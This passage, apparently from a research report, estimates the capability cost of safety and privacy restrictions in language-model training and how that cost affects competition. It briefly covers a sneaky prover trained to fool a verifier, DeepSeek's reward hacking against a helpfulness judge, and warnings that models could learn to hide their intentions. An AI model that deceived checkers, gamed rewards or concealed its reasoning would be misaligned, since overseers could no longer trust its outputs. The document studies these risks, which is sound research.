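The game's setup may account for part of this loss. One network played both the helpful and the deceptive prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because learning to deceive the verifier changed the same weights. The prover also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suspected that they had overestimated the capability loss, and proposed using a second model to write the explanation.

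The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier a tenth as large as the one in the main experiments, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved more problems, but its solutions were also hard to follow.

### Using a separate translator

Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach. They first trained a solver, rewarding only correct answers, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, received each problem with the solver's solution and rewrote the solution so that a small verifier could check it. The translator lost reward if its final answer differed from the solver's. As in the original game, a sneaky version tried to get the verifier to accept wrong answers.

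The solver and translator both started from the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, and the verifier had 1.5 billion weights. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 |
| Solver, trained for correctness alone | 57.0 |
| Translator, rewriting the solver's solutions | 56.9 |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3 |

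The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, but this was easy because its prompt included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. It did so 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find its explanations easier to check. They report only that the text became shorter and better structured.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the improvement. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator wrote that the library lent 42 books and then 126, and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps and answered 126. A reader could tell which answer was right only by doing the missing addition.

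The gap of almost 35 points between the solver and the model trained for both aims doesn't reliably measure how much the restriction reduces capability either. Kim and Lee changed several details of the original game, including the models and the training algorithm, and their version stopped at the fourth round. They also acknowledge that the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may be another main cause of its low score.

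Still, the experiment suggests that when a restriction concerns only how the model presents an answer, the developer can leave the problem-solving model alone and apply the restriction to a second one. This takes extra computation, since every solution has to be written twice. It also doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the solver's reasoning, because Kim and Lee's measure of faithfulness compares only the final answers. A developer worried about hidden motives would also need to inspect the solver's original text. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training that text to look good could make the problem worse by teaching the model to hide its intentions.

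### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a similar choice at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models built on the same base model, which has 671 billion weights. For R1-Zero, the company started with reinforcement learning, without worked examples. It rewarded correct answers and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

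For R1, DeepSeek began with a warm start, fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples before reinforcement learning. It then added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The table shows R1's scores, as percentages, through its stages of training. AIME and CNMO are mathematics competitions, GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction-following.

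| Model or stage | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the worked examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

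The training on worked examples started from the base model, not from R1-Zero, although the paper describes the lower AIME score that followed as a partial degradation. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME, so the worked examples alone raised its score about 70% as much as reinforcement learning did for R1-Zero. They also made the model much better at following instructions.

These examples were available only because DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero without the language restriction. The company had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems and kept the readable attempts with correct answers. Another model then improved the wording and translated the reasoning into the language of the question. To make R1, DeepSeek trained a new copy of the base model on these edited examples. R1 took 41,000 processor-hours to train, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, but a developer without R1-Zero would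 have needed another source of examples.

The language reward seems to have reduced capability only slightly. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-weight model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but its language stayed consistent with the reward, and it scored about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. This comparison used only one small model that had already learned to reason from R1's examples, so the loss could be larger for a model that has to discover its own methods.

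The final R1 remained 9.3 points behind R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points behind on GPQA, although it was ahead on the other three tests in the table. Those gaps can't be attributed to the language reward alone, because the two models also differed in starting point, training examples and amount of reinforcement learning. Measuring the reward's full effect would require training another R1 in the same way without the reward.

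DeepSeek waited much longer to reward helpfulness and safety. Its last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and these rewards applied only in the final 400. Other models trained to judge responses provided the rewards. The safety judge was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it assessed the reasoning as well as the answer.

The company kept this period short because its experiments showed reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. As training against the helpfulness judge continued, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. Starting a restriction early gives the model more time to find such flaws. This is less of a problem for a simple rule, such as counting words in the right language, than for a trained judge. A developer using a safety judge from the first step would probably have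 to keep retraining it on the model's latest exploits, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier.

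## Restrictions that are expensive from the first step

Most of the pretraining restrictions described so far lowered general test scores by a few points at most, but others can lower them far more. Differentially private training adds noise to every update so that the model can't memorise individual passages. Weight-sparse training forces nearly all of a network's weights to zero so that people can follow how it works. A developer may also exclude all text it has no permission to use, or all text written after a certain date.

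### Hiding the influence of each example

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word, including names and phone numbers. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the finished model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's text, and let O be any set of possible finished models. Training is differentially private if

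P(D produces a model in O) ≤ e^ε · P(D′ produces a model in O) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Suppose ε is 2, δ is negligible, and a model trained without a certain passage has a 1% chance of revealing a certain phone number. Adding the passage to the training data can raise that chance to at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes every training step. The software calculates a separate gradient for each example, shortens (or "clips") any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds random noise to the total:

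update = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σCz]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, B is the batch size, σ sets the amount of noise, and z is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Clipping caps each example's influence, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular example was used.

Private training needs enormous batches to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. Every weight receives noise, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, p, as Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*. After averaging over a batch of B examples, the noise is about σC√p/B, while the averaged gradient can't be longer than C. With a billion weights and a σ of 0.614, the noise would be about 19 times the largest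 possible gradient with 1,024 examples per batch, and about 4% of it with 518,000.

### VaultGemma

Google used those last settings to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, privately from the first step. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares VaultGemma with Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. All scores are percentages.

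| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| BoolQ | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma averages 14 points less than Gemma 3. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say it is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the gap is closer to six years. On the six tests with scores for all three models, GPT-2 averages 46.2% and VaultGemma 43.1%. Most of GPT-2's lead comes from ARC-Challenge, where it also beats Gemma 3, which makes the score suspect. Without that test, GPT-2 averages 47.5% and VaultGemma 46.4%.

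VaultGemma used the data and older design of Gemma 2, so Gemma 3 isn't a matched baseline. Comparing models of equal size also leaves out most of the extra computation that VaultGemma required. Its 100,000 updates processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through its 13 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that took about 3 × 10^23 operations. At the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per weight, the same computation would have trained an unrestricted model with about 50 billion weights.

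Google chose a small model deliberately. McKenna and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels and used the results to predict how best to allocate a given amount of compute. With 10^22 operations, the best private model had about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. At moderate levels of privacy, the best ratio was between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight.

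They also found a point beyond which extra compute hardly helped unless the developer collected more data or accepted weaker privacy. With text from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the model improved little after about 10^20 operations. An unrestricted developer would not reach such a limit so early, so the gap between their models would grow as both used more compute.

### Which knowledge the noise removes

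VaultGemma scored almost three-quarters lower than Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, the test of factual recall, but lost much less on everyday reasoning. This difference follows from the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn facts that appear in only one sequence, but can still learn those that appear in many.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models wrote accurate encyclopedia articles. Each model wrote an article from a title, and another language model checked its statements against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model that trained on the same mix of text but has about twice as many weights. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data predated all of those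 articles.

The private model made false statements about details it hadn't learned instead of leaving them out. These errors could matter more to a hospital than a lower exam score. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and varied how often each fact appeared. When ε was 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those repeated 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. These results overstate the difficulty for a model like VaultGemma, which spreads the noise over far larger batches and learned some facts at an ε of 2.

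The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Google counted each copy of a sequence separately, so the bound has to be applied once per copy. With three copies and an ε of 2, the factor is e⁶, about 400, so a 1% chance of revealing something could in principle become a certainty.

Google prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, while Gemma 2's 2-billion-weight model completed 10.9%. A developer that wants to protect widely copied personal details would therefore have to remove duplicates as well as add noise.

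### Adding the noise only in fine-tuning

A developer can avoid most of this loss by pretraining normally on public text and adding noise only when it fine-tunes on private text. Li, Tramèr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 this way to turn small tables of facts into sentences. With an ε of 3, their best models scored about 62 on BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches sentences written by people. An older type of model trained without privacy protection scored about 65.

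Training privately from the start worked very badly on the same task. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites results from Li, Tramèr and colleagues for GPT-2 with no public pretraining. The model scored 65.7 when trained without noise and 15.5 with it, low enough that a reader would struggle to get the gist of its output. The comparison exaggerates how much a late start would help in large-scale pretraining, because this model had to learn English from a small set of examples.

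Bu and colleagues offer an explanation for why noise does more harm early on. They estimate how much a training step improves the model, per example, as

½‖G‖⁴ / [B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²·tr(H)/(Bc²)]

G is the average gradient, H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, Σ measures how much the gradients of different examples vary, and c is the average shrinkage from clipping. Only the last term in the denominator comes from the noise, and it grows with tr(H), the total curvature. In an experiment with an image model, tr(H) stayed high for much of pretraining but fell quickly in fine-tuning. Larger batches reduce the noise term but increase the first term, so they can't solve the problem alone.

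This suggests switching to private training partway through pretraining. Bu and colleagues trained an image model without noise on 1.3 million public images, then with noise on 11 million others, at an ε of 8. It classified 41.5% of images correctly in a test with about 11,000 categories, compared with about 47% for the best ordinary models.

Adding noise late in training causes little loss of capability only if the private data mainly teaches a skill or a format. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct statements from 32.9% to 37.7%. With an ε of 16 the share was 33.8%, and with an ε of 8 it was 31.6%, so the model had gained little or nothing from the new articles. The noise didn't noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge.

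A late start also leaves the pretraining text unprotected. If the model has memorised someone's address from a web page, private fine-tuning doesn't erase it, and anyone with the weights can try to extract it. *Position* (2022) questions whether such a model should be called private, since text on the open web may be there without the consent of the people it describes. Starting late is reasonable for a hospital that trusts its pretrained model and wants to protect only its own patients, but not for a developer that promises to protect everyone in the training data.

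### Networks with most weights at zero

In an ordinary network, each neuron has thousands of connections and takes part in many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to work out how the network reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network simpler from the start. They trained models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

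To see how a model performed a task, the team removed as many parts as possible while the model could still do the task well. They call the remaining parts a circuit. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In the sparse model, one neuron detects the opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later part of the network copies the type from the opening mark. The complete circuit has nine connections, few enough for a person to check each one.

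Another circuit determined how many brackets should close a list. The researchers saw that it averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, and predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Finding such failures in advance is the main safety benefit of this restriction. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights also make sense individually, which is much rarer in ordinary models.

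Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, so effective compute is 0.1% to 1% of the compute used. Part of this gap comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits designed for such blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Better software and training methods could narrow the gap, but the team expects sparse networks always to be less efficient than ordinary ones.

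Enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to understand. However, it was hard to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Even here, tightening the limit gradually worked better than imposing the full limit sooner. The networks began with all their weights in use, and the team tightened the limit over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

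The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each model's internal activity into the other's at every stage of processing. They could then change one understandable signal in the sparse model and transfer that change to the ordinary model.

Changing the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a network with only four layers.

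This approach doesn't restrict the ordinary model, so that model keeps its abilities. But the developer has to train a second, inefficient model and trust that the translation captures whatever matters. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the expense by explaining only a few important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

### Training only on permitted text

Some developers want to train only on text they have clear permission to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, the basis for the Comma family of models. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens before cleaning, less than a fifth of what SmolLM2 trained on. That can be enough for a small model, but a developer of large models would soon have to repeat text or find more.

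A milder rule is to leave out websites whose owners ask AI companies not to collect their text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models with 1.5 billion weights, trained with and without text from these sites. As of January 2025, the difference in general knowledge was close to zero. In specialised fields such as biomedical research, leaving out major publishers lowered performance.

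The study trained some models from scratch and continued training others that had seen only permitted text, as a developer might after obtaining the right to use more material. The results suggest that high-quality copyrighted sources could help in specialised fields even if they are added later. A developer could therefore begin with permitted text and buy a licence for medical journals if its customers need them. Training on a publisher's text first and trying to remove it later is riskier because of the problems with unlearning described earlier.

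The near-zero result may depend on how few sites currently opt out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that 2.9% of Slovak websites listed by Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, had opted out. The figure was 4.8% among sites missing from that list, because sites that block the archive's collector rarely appear in it. A baseline built from Common Crawl may already lack some of the text whose removal a study is trying to measure. Site counts are also a poor measure of how much text the sites hold, since one scientific publisher may matter more than thousands of small shops.

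### A model that stops at 1930

Leaving out all modern text is a much more drastic restriction. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a comparison model on web pages. The two models have the same architecture and training compute, according to the developers' model page (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*).

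The historical model did worse on average, but leaving out questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Some of the remaining gap comes from poor transcription. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that old text transcribed by conventional software was 30% as effective for training as the same text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. A developer restricted to good digital text wouldn't have this problem, so the gap overstates the loss from the date limit.

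The loss of knowledge is clearer in programming. The researchers gave historical models a few example Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than their modern twins, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. The historical models improved slowly with size.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight model with an even earlier cut-off performs competitively on general tests. Llama 3.1 8B, the modern model it is compared with, differs in much more than the date of its text, so this result can't isolate the effect of the cut-off.

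### Why some restrictions are so expensive

One possible explanation is that a restriction reduces capability only slightly when it affects a small, easily separated part of the data, but substantially when it changes every update or removes text that nothing else can replace.

Filtering out biology had little effect on general scores but lowered scores more in chemistry and medicine, which are hard to separate from biology. Website opt-outs barely affected general knowledge, which many sites repeat, but lowered performance in biomedicine, where a few publishers hold much of the best text. The historical model could learn grammar and arithmetic from old books, but not programming.

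The fact that a restriction changes every training update is a less reliable sign that it will greatly reduce capability. Korbak and colleagues' tags and the safety verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* affect text throughout training, but they did little harm to scores on general language and knowledge tests, perhaps because they leave the original text in place. In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's language reward did little harm to its small test model, but rewarding easily checked solutions greatly reduced accuracy.

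Private training probably does so much damage because its noise hides whatever the model could learn from only a few examples. The model still learns common patterns, which appear in thousands of sequences, but loses rare facts. This fits the idea that the damage comes from losing irreplaceable text better than the idea that changing every update is harmful in itself. It would also explain why private fine-tuning does less damage, since public pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs.

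The penalty for weight-sparse networks has different causes. These networks can train on all the text, but they have far fewer connections to store what they learn, and current processors handle sparse connections inefficiently. Part of this penalty would remain regardless of which data the developer chose or when they applied the restriction.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is the clearest exception in the other direction. Their documents about well-behaved AI made up only a tiny share of the training text, so adding them should have had almost no effect on capability, but capability fell by several points. Unless that drop was due to chance, the new documents interfered with other abilities in a way the explanation doesn't account for.

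A developer considering a new restriction can first ask what the model would learn only from the affected text, then check by training a small model with the restriction and an otherwise identical one without it. For private training, this test would probably understate the capability loss in a large model, because McKenna and colleagues found a limit on useful compute, which matters more as the compute budget grows.

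## Judging whether the cost makes a developer uncompetitive

A restriction that lowers a model's scores by a point may do no commercial harm, or it may send customers to a rival whose model is a point better. To tell which, a developer has to know what its rivals compete on and how far behind them the loss would leave it. Expressing the loss as a delay helps, because developers usually describe their leads over one another in months.

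### Three taxes and three kinds of competition

Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the capability a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort spent on safety work, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a pretrained model safe enough to release.

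Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computation the safer model needs when people use it. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one to match the baseline, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, it writes three extra answers on one task in ten, which comes to 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first answer as well.)

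In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it about as soon.

Whether completion date, performance or price matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines one future in which the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so fast that its owner gains decisive power. A project whose system was twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer to build. In a second future, AI agents take over the economy gradually over several decades. The completion date hardly matters there, and the designs with the best combination of performance and price spread. In a third, rival factions compete for most of a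 decade, and the faction with the best strategic advice wins, even if that advice is expensive.

The market for chatbots and coding agents resembles the second future more than the other two. Leike warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. His essay's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike adds that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

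Early and late restrictions have different weaknesses. A data filter applied from the start of training usually reduces performance only slightly outside subjects close to the removed one, and running it takes little computation. But it can cause delays, because developers have to build and test the filter before pretraining begins, and a serious mistake may mean repeating pretraining.

Leike's third tax leaves most of this out, because it measures only the time after the pretrained model exists. By that measure, an early restriction could even save time, because less is left to fix afterwards. Kokotajlo's date-competitiveness covers the whole project, so it is the better measure for comparing an early restriction with a late one.

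A restriction added late is quick to apply and revise, but it can damage a model's reasoning or make it refuse many more harmless requests. Some restrictions, such as SafeBeam, also make every answer more expensive, which makes a model less competitive on cost.

Development taxes are a greater burden for small developers. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that most of this expense would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. Most of the cost of a filter or a set of rewritten documents is also similar across model sizes.

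Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "training competitiveness" for a related test of whether a team that is ahead could train its model in the safer way without losing its lead. The test covers the expense and time of building a system, but the quality of the finished system is a separate matter. To apply the test, a developer needs to know the size of its lead and how long the restriction would delay training.

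### Turning lost compute into lost time

Suppose that the effective compute behind the best models grows g-fold each year, and that a restriction wastes a share t of it. The restricted developer then has 1 − t times as much effective compute as an unrestricted one. It reaches the unrestricted developer's present level after τ years, where

(1 − t)·g^τ = 1

Taking logarithms gives

τ = ln[1/(1 − t)] / ln g

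For the 18% loss in the worked example above, the delay is 52 days if g is 4 and 31 days if g is 10.

Estimates of g depend on what they include. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold.

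Developers have also been using more computing power each year, and the two trends together amount to roughly a tenfold increase per year. A g of 4 therefore suits a developer whose computing budget is flat, and a g of 10 suits one whose budget is growing as fast as the leaders'.

The table applies the formula to the compute losses from earlier experiments, all on small models, and to an illustrative loss of 18%.

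| Restriction | Effective compute lost | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking, on general subjects | 5% | 14 days | 8 days |
| Weak biology filter, on medicine, chemistry and the environment | 7% | 19 days | 12 days |
| Worked example | 18% | 52 days | 31 days |
| Strict biology filter, on medicine, chemistry and the environment | 67% | 292 days | 176 days |
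| Weight-sparse network | 99% to 99.9% | 3.3 to 5.0 years | 2.0 to 3.0 years |

Most developers could probably absorb the first two delays, but none could absorb the last and still sell a general-purpose model. The strict biology filter is harder to judge because the model trained with it was six to ten months behind on medicine and chemistry but slightly ahead on history and geography. That would seriously hurt a company that sells to hospitals but might not matter to one that sells a writing assistant.

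How much these delays matter depends on the size of the developer's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 52-day delay would use up more than half of a three-month lead, but about 14% to 29% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

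Faster progress shortens the delay but doesn't improve the restricted model. At any given date, it still performs like a model trained with 18% less compute, so customers comparing it with an unrestricted model will see the same gap whether g is 4 or 10. The delay in days is most useful when timing decides which developer wins. For ordinary sales, the gap in performance or price is more useful.

### Where the conversion goes wrong

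The formula treats a restriction as a one-time loss, after which the restricted developer improves as fast as everyone else. That assumption is reasonable for a filter that removes a fixed subject, but less so for a limit that shuts the developer out of future improvements.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

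By that measure, a developer still using text collected in 2019 would have needed 12 times as much compute in 2025 as one with current data. Under the formula, this is a delay of 13 to 22 months, and it would grow as other developers' data improved. The experiments were small and used fairly easy tests, so the ratio could differ at the frontier. Even so, a developer considering a restriction such as a ban on all unlicensed text should ask which later improvements in data it would miss, as well as what it would lose today.

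Pretraining isn't the only source of progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

This can leave out much of a developer's progress. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, although almost three years separated them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A developer in that position could have made up for a modest setback in pretraining with better post-training. But a restriction that damaged reinforcement learning could have put it far behind without changing the formula's result.

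The rate of progress can also change too suddenly to plan for. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on unseen text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these data to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A developer can use those figures to convert a gap in loss into days of progress. A gap of 0.01, if measured on the same text, would have equaled 166 days at the 2025 rate and 23 days at the rate a year later, so the same restriction would have seemed a much smaller setback.

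The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then began applying the research it had built up. If so, the jump shows one company catching up, and a developer that planned its next model using the recent rate would underestimate the delay.

Scale makes the estimate even less certain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many training improvements help small models only a little but help large ones much more. In a made-up example, a new design saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company with a small budget may therefore improve more slowly than the published estimates of g suggest, and take longer to make up the same loss.

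Developers that are catching up to others may be less affected. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates that the least compute needed to match an existing level of capability has fallen about 60-fold a year. The estimate involves some subjective weighting. At that rate, an 18% loss delays a developer by only 18 days. This figure applies to a company repeating what others have already done, so it is little reassurance to one that is trying to lead.

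Another approach starts from test scores, which include the effects of post-training. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. One point therefore equals about 26 days of progress.

However, the index is too imprecise to measure most of the losses in this field. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is five points wide, or more than four months of progress. A developer would do better to compare its restricted model with a matched baseline on the same questions, then use the index only to convert the difference into time.

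### As AI does more of the research

The share of its resources that a developer must devote to safety may change once AI systems do much of the research themselves. That share will have to rise to keep risk at the same level if the systems become good at capability research first, but it could fall if they become good at safety research first.

Capability research probably has an early advantage over safety research because its results are easier to measure. A developer can count how many programming problems a new model solves, but has no comparable count of the ways it might misuse its abilities.

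The required share could be highest for systems that are somewhat better than people at most things. Weaker systems have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, and by the time anyone builds much stronger ones, earlier systems may have worked out how to build them safely. AI might also help companies and governments negotiate limits, which would make a high share easier to accept. This is speculative, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume the losses measured today will stay the same.

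A developer can tolerate a very large performance tax on AI it uses for safety research, because that AI doesn't have to win customers. In Leike's example, the research would use 1% of a new model's development budget. If the restricted system needed 11 times as much computation, the share would rise to only 11%. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty could be acceptable, depending on the amount of work.

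This has two limits. If each generation of models loses capability and then does the safety research for the next, the losses can compound. The research also has to be finished on time, because otherwise the only remaining option is to slow everyone down. A restriction that greatly reduces capability, such as weight-sparse training, might therefore suit an internal research system long before it suits a product.

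Making safety easier to achieve doesn't always reduce risk. In a formal model by Robert Trager and co-authors, developers trade safety against performance. If safety becomes easier to achieve, a developer may respond by building something more powerful, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

A simplified calculation shows when that response outweighs the improvement. Let p be the power of the model that a developer releases and h the risk per unit of power, so that the total risk is hp. Suppose that the developer gains 2√p from the release, and would lose D in a disaster. It chooses the p that maximises

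2√p − Dhp

which is p = 1/(Dh)². If safety research halves h, the developer releases a model four times as powerful, and the total risk doubles.

The result depends on how much extra power is worth. If the gain is −1/p instead of 2√p, it levels off sooner, and the best choice is p = 1/√(Dh). Halving h raises the power by only 41%, so the total risk falls by 29%. In general, the total risk rises if halving h leads the developer to more than double the power. Strong competition makes this more likely, because a small lead in performance can then win many customers.

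The developer may be acting rationally when this happens, since it may gain more than it expects to lose. But D includes only the developer's own losses, and most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. Data filtering could have the same effect on a smaller scale. A company that would have kept a model's weights private might publish them because it had filtered the training data for virology, even though the filter missed some of it and did nothing about other dangers.

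### Restrictions that improve the product

Some safety training has a negative tax because it makes a model more useful. Leike notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of about the same size. On requests from OpenAI's users, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A pretrained model only continues text, so training it to do what people want was good for both safety and sales.

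Optimists conclude that safety researchers should look for more methods like this. They argue that companies will build more capable systems anyway, and that if the safest method also produces the most capable system, even a company that cares only about profit will adopt it without enforcement.

Critics reply that the comparison with a base model mixes two kinds of training. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions, which made it more useful, but it also learned to avoid harmful answers, which may well have made it slightly less useful. To measure the effect of learning to avoid harmful answers alone, OpenAI would have needed a baseline trained in the same way by people who rewarded only helpfulness.

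A mixture of training data can hide the loss caused by one part of it. In SafeLM, the refusals and moral lessons, which most resemble a restriction, lowered the average score, but the rewritten documents had already raised it by slightly more.

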